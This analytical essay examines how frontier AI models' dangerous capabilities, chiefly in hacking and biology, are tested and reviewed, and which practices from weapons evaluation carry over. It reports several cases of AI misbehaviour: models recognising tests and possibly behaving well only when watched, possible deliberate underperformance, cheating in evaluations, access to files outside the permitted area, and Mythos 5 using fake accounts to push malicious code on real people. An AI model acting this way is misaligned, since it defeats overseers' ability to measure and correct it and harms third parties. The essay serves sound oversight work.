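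Lin himself raises the main objection to all this, which is that nobody will try a new idea if everyone says it will never work. GPS, for example, looked unpromising to auditors in 1977. One group of economists he cites found that overconfident chief executives were better at exploiting innovative opportunities, while another found that they overestimated the returns on their investments. Lin concludes that high confidence is useful as long as people keep adjusting it to the evidence.

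An invented example shows when the objection is serious. Suppose an agency has ten ideas that would each cost $500 million to develop, about what the navy spent on the railgun, and one of them would work. Developing all ten costs $5 billion. Trying each one in a $20 million experiment and developing only what passes costs at most $700 million. If the experiment wrongly rejects the good idea three times in ten, the agency saves about $4.5 billion on average but runs a 30 per cent risk of losing the one success. That is a bad bargain if the success is worth more than about $15 billion, as GPS may well have been. Testing the rejected ideas again would cost at most another $200 million, and would cut the risk to 9 per cent if the second round's mistakes were unrelated to the first round's. Sceptical review is therefore much less dangerous when rejected ideas can be reconsidered.

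Requiring a technology to pass through stages also works badly when nobody can build a small version of it. The atomic bomb was at about technology readiness level 2 or 3 when Roosevelt approved work on it in January 1942, and a rule requiring level 7 before any large spending would have stopped it. The Pentagon also skipped the usual stages when it rushed the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system into service, with much worse results. But the bomb would have fitted in an aircraft on any of the physicists' estimates, whereas GMD's success depended on telling a warhead from a decoy balloon, and nobody had shown that its interceptors could.

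## How are dangerous AI capabilities reviewed now, and what have the reviews found?

AI developers have adopted something like the go/no-go points that Lin recommends for weapons programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Their own staff and outside reviewers test whether a new model has reached one.

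A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to reach this level. The definition has no number for "many" and no test for "hardened", so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a given set of results meets it.

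Developers can also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to two of them, one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that helps people develop novel biological or chemical weapons. The changes may be improvements, but they make it harder to compare findings of "not crossed" from year to year.

### How reviewers test a model

The cheapest method is a benchmark, a set of questions or self-contained puzzles for a model to solve. Its main weakness is that models soon get nearly everything right, and the scores then no longer show which of two strong models is better.

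For hacking, reviewers also use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The model starts with some access to the network and has to work its way to a target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, studied more than 30 leading AI systems in its first two years or so. It gets some models before release, with the safeguards switched off. Until recently, its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, as AISI acknowledged.

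An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. It takes months, but it is the only one of these methods that shows what people can do in hands-on tasks. Outside reviewers may also read a developer's risk report and judge whether its evidence supports its conclusions, usually without testing the model themselves. The developer decides how much they see.

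All the tests depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators gave it poor tools and too little time.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview overhyped?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access and up to $100 million of free use so they could secure their own code. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests, and that its release had caused no catastrophe.

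Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the dispute using published evidence and a few details that test makers supplied privately. It distinguishes finding a flaw in code from exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

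The sceptics had some excuse for missing this. Several of the scores they compared came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others came from tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

The benchmarks also count success differently. Most give a model one try at each task, but OpenAI's internal cyber ranges count a task as solved if any of 16 tries works. A model that succeeds on one try in ten would score 10 per cent under the first rule and, if the tries are independent, about 81 per cent under the second. The benchmarks can still be combined into an index as long as each applies the same rule to every model, but a single score means little to a reader who doesn't know the rule.

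The evidence about finding flaws was weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false positives. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage was probably in raising fewer false positives overall and in judging which flaws mattered most. Measuring any gain in finding flaws would require testing Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget.

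"Seven months ahead of trend" is a comparison with other models, so a company that wants to know whether its network would survive an attack needs a different kind of test.

### A network with no planted way in

In April, Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network's designers had built in an attack route for a model to find.

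AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder test, Zero Energy, which has no planted route and took five months to build. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The test imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate sections for corporate, management and research computers, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection on the machines. The model starts on an attacker's computer with a network connection but no login. AISI gave the models one objective, to obtain the scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account, and no other guidance.

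*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so the perfect score does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. But AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the change since April a rapid advance.

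Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. No security staff were watching, and a 15-hour break-in would have given them time to notice something. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not apply to the versions the public can use. It had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well on simulated machines. The software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

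A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Real companies make mistakes like this too, but the institute had meant to test the harder route, and the runs do not show whether the models could have got past the outer defences. However, Zorz notes that the models could have done better with a human helper, a bigger budget or better tools.

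The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models. The results fit the second part of OpenAI's definition quite well, because the models devised new techniques against a protected target when given only a goal. They are weaker evidence for the first part, which concerns many real systems, because they come from one simulated network. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) and on simulated attacks (CyScenarioBench). The table combines the scores in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with the results from Zero Energy.

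| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are rough. Still, neither model solved any challenge in the top category, which is a reason not to treat the Zero Energy result as proof that GPT-6 Astra can break into every system.

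The same change of model roughly doubled several of Irregular's scores but took Zero Energy from complete failure to complete success. A long attack can fail at any step, so steady improvement on each step may look like a sudden jump in completed attacks. A model that got each step of a 32-step attack right 90 per cent of the time would finish about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it would finish 72 per cent. This arithmetic is too simple, because real agents can go back and try again, but it shows why a test that records only complete break-ins gives little warning.

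### What the laboratory trial can rule out

Forecasters greatly overestimated how well the 153 novices in Active Site's laboratory trial would do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The trial was carefully designed, with novices randomly assigned to the two groups and samples graded by staff who did not know which group they came from. The novices received no instructions beyond safety and AI training, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI models' safety filters were off.

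The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The internet group's success rate was 6.6 per cent, so the interval corresponds to a rate with AI of between 1.6 and 17 per cent. The difference in the core result was not statistically significant, but the result is compatible both with AI badly misleading the novices and with AI more than doubling their chances of success.

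The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because the internet group had only five successes, the AI group would have needed 13 successes, or 17 per cent, for the difference to be significant by the usual standard. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

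Hong and colleagues later used a statistical model to combine the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, so that they could learn more from the same participants.

| Estimate | Success with AI relative to success without | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Core tasks, combined model | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

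The combined estimates are less reliable than a planned comparison, because the researchers chose the method after the trial. But they are consistent with other signs of a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of those without AI. A tenfold improvement for beginners looks very unlikely with those models.

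Users with more practice might have gained more from AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using it, yet 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The trial also left out buying the materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The last session was in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, so the models were already months old when the results became public.

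The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the trial's design.

### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

The August *Risk Report* also argues that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its models were hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely that they had a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It rated its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such a misalignment. The report also includes a review of the argument by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which is hardly independent.

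Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed this part of the report in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

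The reviewers' reason matters more than their verdict, since if a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the next model may not be safe. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 within weeks of the review.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they were judging Anthropic's argument and had to take its test results largely on trust. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

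METR had much more information for its next review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, draws on extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could still remove confidential material, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material affected the findings. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. The two reviews covered different dangers, so the contrast doesn't show that better access produced the more critical finding.

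### Would the tests catch a sudden step in biology?

Anthropic has two thresholds for models that can help with chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapons and a higher one for novel kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability before it happened.

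The sudden jump on Zero Energy gives that doubt some support. Progress in biology is harder to observe because reviewers can't responsibly test whether a model helps people make a new weapon by letting them try, so they have to use safer substitutes. Recording partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did at 22 steps, would give earlier warning than counting finished projects, but it might not help if a model's main contribution were an idea that no test covered.

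It is not yet known whether Anthropic's biology judgement on Mythos 5.2 was right. A year without an attack would be weak evidence that it was, because few people want to make a biological weapon and Anthropic's safeguards may stop those who try.

### When a model suspects a test

Models increasingly write in their visible reasoning that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one alignment evaluation. Such evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, and a model that behaves well because it expects to be observed may behave differently when it is not.

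Anthropic's own results for Mythos 5.2 are hard to interpret for this reason. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or passwords from outside the permitted area in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. It also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. According to a *Help Net Security* report on the release (November 2026), Anthropic admitted that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

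A similar disagreement followed an accident in the British tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but the evaluators had left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would only partly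 settle this, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These limits make the tests less realistic, because the evaluators had allowed internet access to give the model the same tools as a real attacker.

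If a model suspects it is being tested, its reassuring results are more doubtful than its alarming ones. A model can't break into Zero Energy by pretending, so that result stands whatever the model believed about its surroundings. But a model could fail a biology test on purpose, or leave forbidden files alone only while it thinks someone is checking. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities in the limitations of its August report, saying that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

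## Which of these practices transfer to AI, and which do not?

AI reviewers have to consider that a model might fail a test on purpose, a problem weapons reviewers never had with missiles. AI also differs from weapons in several other ways that affect how well the older practices work.

### How AI differs from a weapon

Weapons reviewers could often rely on physical limits, as Ashton Carter did with laser beams. Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* contrasts hardware, which is limited by physics and manufacturing, with technologies for organising information, whose limits are much less tangible. AI is mostly the second kind, and nobody can calculate an upper limit on what a language model of a given size could do.

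AI also improves faster. AISI measures models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, as METR does for software. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, the length would grow about 34-fold in two years, the time the American Physical Society took to study boost-phase defence.

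A second copy of a model requires only more computers, whereas each additional atomic bomb required more uranium or plutonium from enormous factories. A thousand attempts to break into AISI's hardest simulated network would cost about $168,000 at the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins.

Some dangerous AI abilities appear without anyone planning them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. When a sponsor asks for money to build a new weapon, the request gives officials a reason to commission a review. No such request is made for an unplanned ability, so reviewers have to look for it in every strong new model.

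The company that trained an AI model usually decides who may test it without its safeguards. Outsiders were in a similar position with the X-ray laser, which only a government could test.

An AI model may also detect that it is being tested. In one experiment, AISI ran an AI agent inside a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the operators was and what some of the institute's recent research involved.

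### What still limits the harm

There is a good argument that these differences matter less than they seem, because serious harm usually takes more than a capable model. Someone making a biological weapon needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and the novices in Active Site's trial completed no more of the core work with AI than without it. Lin adds that economic, cognitive and organisational limits also constrain software, especially in a crisis. One of his examples is a military program for finding missiles in images. When its testers changed the viewing angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but assigned 90 per cent confidence to its wrong answers. The program dates from 2021 or earlier, so it is better evidence about how armies adopt software than about what current models can do.

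The argument should be weakest for hacking, where the whole attack can take place in software. Even there, the damage was slow to appear. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials still had not seen one in early November.

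Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, so the increase had probably begun while officials were still saying they could not see one. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, against well-known weaknesses. The agency thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

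This partly supports the argument about limits, since an organisation that had fixed the well-known weaknesses was much safer. But it also shows that models can do harm by making old attacks faster and cheaper, which a reviewer who looked only for the most advanced attacks would have missed. Organisational limits may also slow defenders more than attackers. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

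Reviewers should include these limits in their verdicts, but check them as often as the models. Vannevar Bush was wrong about the long-range missile because he treated one such limit, the weight of the warhead, as permanent.

### The practices, one by one

Reviewers' access to raw data is a practice that transfers fully to AI. For an AI model, the raw data are the full records of its test runs, along with the number of tries and the computing budget. Reviewers need them because a score does not show how the model got it. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and a reviewer who saw only the scores could not tell cheating from a real break-in.

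Independent repetition transfers too, and it is cheap for AI. Repeating the hafnium experiment took a synchrotron, whereas the twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test used about $2,000 worth of computing, going by the median. But negative results are less informative for AI. The Argonne physicists could use their null result to set an upper limit on any real effect. AISI could not set such a limit when GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test, because more time, more computing or different instructions might have changed the result. AISI calls even the successes "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

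A review of AI also has to cover the step most likely to fail, which DARPA's panel on hafnium production did not do. For hacking, it should ask whether a model can break into a system, stay unnoticed and do damage. It should also specify who does each step, because a person can do the steps that a model cannot. For example, a model that cannot buy laboratory supplies may still be dangerous if its user already has them.

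The requirement gap transfers to AI only if reviewers can break the harmful task into steps and measure them. AI has no equivalent of a laser's megawatts, and the choice of unit can change the size of the gap a lot. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, which gives a gap of only about 1.5 (32 divided by 22). But the model finished the whole attack in just three of ten attempts. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, that success rate would mean it failed 3.7 per cent of the steps it tried. To finish nine times in ten, it would have to fail only 0.33 per cent, which gives a gap of about 11.

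The failure rate is the better measure here, because an attacker gains little from completing two-thirds of a break-in. Reviewers can also test skills separately. Irregular has a set of 22 short challenges in attacking networks, exploiting flaws and avoiding detection, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Counting a single success as a solve is generous, but the set covers evasion, which AISI's network tests leave out. The method does not transfer to an ability as broad as general intelligence, because nobody has agreed on what the steps are.

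Studying countermeasures transfers to AI, but reviewers have to consider two kinds. Defenders can patch and monitor their networks, and attackers can look for ways around a model's safeguards. Carter's table of laser satellites is still a good template. A reviewer could use a similar table to show how the verdict changes if the safeguards fail, if security staff are watching, or if the attacker has ten times the budget.

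Independence transfers, but outside reviewers need the developer's permission to do much of the work. They also should not judge their own fixes, which JASON in effect did when it designed the sensor network for the Ho Chi Minh Trail. A team at AISI attacks the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. If the team suggests an improvement, for example, someone else should test it.

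Weapons reviewers could usually assume that a sponsor's claims were exaggerated, but this assumption does not transfer to AI. An AI developer has reasons to exaggerate a model's power to attract customers and investors, but also to understate it, since a dangerous model invites regulation. Reviewers therefore do not know in which direction to correct the developer's claims.

Technology readiness levels are also little use for judging a model's dangerous abilities. They suit technologies that develop gradually, giving reviewers years of warning, but a model may be able to carry out an attack before anyone has thought to ask it to.

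Reviewers can rarely call an AI capability physically impossible, but they can still rule out physical steps in a plan, such as sustaining a chain reaction with less than the critical mass of uranium.

### The same attack, judged in April and in December

Suppose a reviewer had to decide whether an AI model could attack a defended company network without human help. The table shows the conclusions that AISI's published network tests would have supported on two dates. The April column comes from AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, and the December column comes from its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

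| What the attack requires | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a route that nobody planted | Not tested | Done in all 23 completed runs |
| Completing every stage without help | 3 of 10 attempts, on a weakly defended network | All 23 completed runs, on a hardened network |
| Getting past automatic protection | Not tested | Done, with one Windows protection switched off |
| Breaking in from outside, with no foothold | Not tested | Not tested, because a setup error gave extra access |
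| Escaping the notice of security staff | Not tested | Not tested |
| Keeping access and doing damage | Not tested | Not tested |
| Handling a large network with cloud services | Not tested | Not tested |

The top three rows went out of date within eight months. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview had already doubled the earlier success rate of three in ten. That version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system that the April version had failed. The April failure was not good evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment.

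The other four rows are unchanged only because nobody has run the tests, but a reader could easily mistake them for obstacles that AI has yet to overcome. AISI plans to fill one of them with a new version of the network, which will test attacks that start from outside separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. That was accurate, whereas a reviewer who wrote in April that AI could not break into a hardened network would have been wrong by December. But a company's security manager could not tell from AISI's statement how long the uncertainty would last.

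### When should a verdict expire?

Reviewers who find that a model falls short of a requirement should give that verdict an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on it without a new test. They can estimate the date from the size of the gap and the rate of progress. If ability doubles every *D* months and the requirement is *G* times the model's current ability, the gap closes after *D* × log₂ *G* months. A fourfold gap takes two doublings to close, and a tenfold gap takes about 3.3.

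| Requirement gap | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 8 months | 15 years |
| 4 | 9 months | 16 months | 30 years |
| 10 | 16 months | 27 months | 50 years |

The last column uses Kott's estimate of the kinetic energy weapons can deliver per unit of weight. A review's verdict on a gun may stay useful for decades, but a performance gap of the same size in hacking could close before the review is published.

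In April, AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours. Suppose the reviewer guessed that a hardened network would take 80 hours, four times as long. This guess is invented, because AISI cannot say exactly how much harder its new network is. The verdict would have expired in August 2027 using the eight-month estimate, or in late January 2027 using the 4.7-month estimate. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, so even the earlier date would have been more than two months too late.

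The calculation is also rough because the doubling times describe tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, while Mythos Preview completed the 20-hour attack only three times in ten. Correcting for this would have widened the gap and made the expiry date even later. The main problem was that progress sped up. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing.

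Halving the calculated time is a sensible allowance, since AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by almost half in three months. In the example, a new test would then have been due in early September.

A verdict should expire early after events such as the release of a stronger model or an increase in the computing budget. AISI found that letting agents use more computing changes both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. In April it stopped testing Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), when the model was still improving.

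A verdict that relies on a company's safeguards should expire when people can download a model of similar ability, because they can remove that model's safeguards. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, so by that measure an open equivalent would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI warned that the comparison did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps, which is a reason to treat these dates as deadlines for checking whether an equivalent has appeared.

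Putting expiry dates on verdicts can waste reviewers' effort. ALPAC's verdict on machine translation stayed right for at least ten years, so with expiry dates, reviewers would have repeated the study several times and found little change. The waste is small if the test already exists and each run is cheap.

### What if a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm?

Officials may have to act on a probability before a verdict expires. Suppose precautions against a dangerous model would cost $10 million if they proved unnecessary, and failing to take them would cost $200 million if the danger were real. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the expected cost of a false alarm is $10 million × (1 − *p*) and the expected cost of a miss is $200 million × *p*. Precautions are worth taking when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is greater than 1 in 21, about 5 per cent.

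The threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. It rises to 17 per cent if a miss is only five times as bad, and falls to 1 per cent if a miss is 100 times as bad. The calculation also assumes that the precautions prevent all the damage. If they prevent only half, the threshold in the original example is 9 per cent.

The strongest objection to acting on a 5 per cent risk is that officials will nearly always be wrong. If every warning had a probability of exactly 1 in 21, there would be 20 false alarms for each real danger. Suppose each false alarm made people 10 per cent less likely to act on the next warning. After 20 false alarms, only 12 per cent would still act, so the policy would fail in most of the cases it was meant for. It would also save no money, because 20 false alarms at $10 million each would cost as much as the one miss they were supposed to prevent.

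Reviewers can count lost trust as part of the harm a false alarm does. If it makes each false alarm three times as harmful, the threshold rises from about 5 per cent to 13 per cent. The figure of three is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much trust a false alarm about AI destroys. But the loss is surely greater than zero. Forecasters have put an Iranian intercontinental missile about ten years away since the 1990s, and have probably lost trust as a result.

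The Five Eyes warning also shows how hard it is to tell a false alarm from an early one. Anyone judging it in October 2026 would probably have called it a false alarm, because attacks had not increased after the record number of patches. By the end of November there was stronger evidence for the warning, though attacks on old weaknesses still fall short of a transformation of hacking.

Officials can reduce the problem by requiring different levels of evidence for different precautions. In April, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, restrict access and keep full logs. An organisation that follows this advice loses little if the warning is false, because the same measures also protect against ordinary criminals. Holding back a model that millions of people want to use would be a far greater loss, so officials should require stronger evidence before doing it.

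### Proposals for standing review

The British government set up the MAUD Committee to answer a single question, and Congress set up the Rumsfeld Commission to answer another. If verdicts on AI last only months, reviews will have to be repeated, which favours a permanent body.

Britain already has one in AISI, which also works with other governments. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published an assessment of a Chinese model's hacking ability. That month, an international network of similar bodies met in Seoul to discuss how to test models. But AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so the companies could end it.

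The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, goes somewhat further. Developers who sign it commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for developers who search for suitable evaluators and cannot find any.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a profession of auditors who would use secure access to confidential information to check companies' claims about safety and security. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited length to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Such audits would address a weakness of METR's first review of Anthropic, in which METR had to take the company's test results largely on trust.

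All such schemes face an objection about secrecy, because companies do not want outsiders to see their methods and a full account of a successful attack could help criminals. But JASON's record shows that outsiders with security clearances can handle secret work. The more serious worry is that outside testing creates its own risks, as AISI's accident with Mythos 5 showed. An auditor who receives powerful models without safeguards therefore needs security at least as good as the developer's.

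Speed is a harder problem. Two models beat AISI's hardest network the first time the institute used it, and AISI published the results two weeks after OpenAI launched the stronger model. A permanent body can at least keep several tests ready and start on the next one before a model beats the last. It could also agree with developers on a minimum testing period before each release, although each week of delay would cost the developer money and might help a rival that had not agreed.

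Who pays the reviewers may decide how independent they are. If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. If a government agency pays, it can withdraw the funding, as DARPA did to JASON in 2002. A common fund that all large developers pay into would weaken both pressures, provided that neither the companies nor a single agency could choose the reviewers. The computing for a test like AISI's costs little, so most of the money would go to skilled staff, whom AI companies also want to hire.
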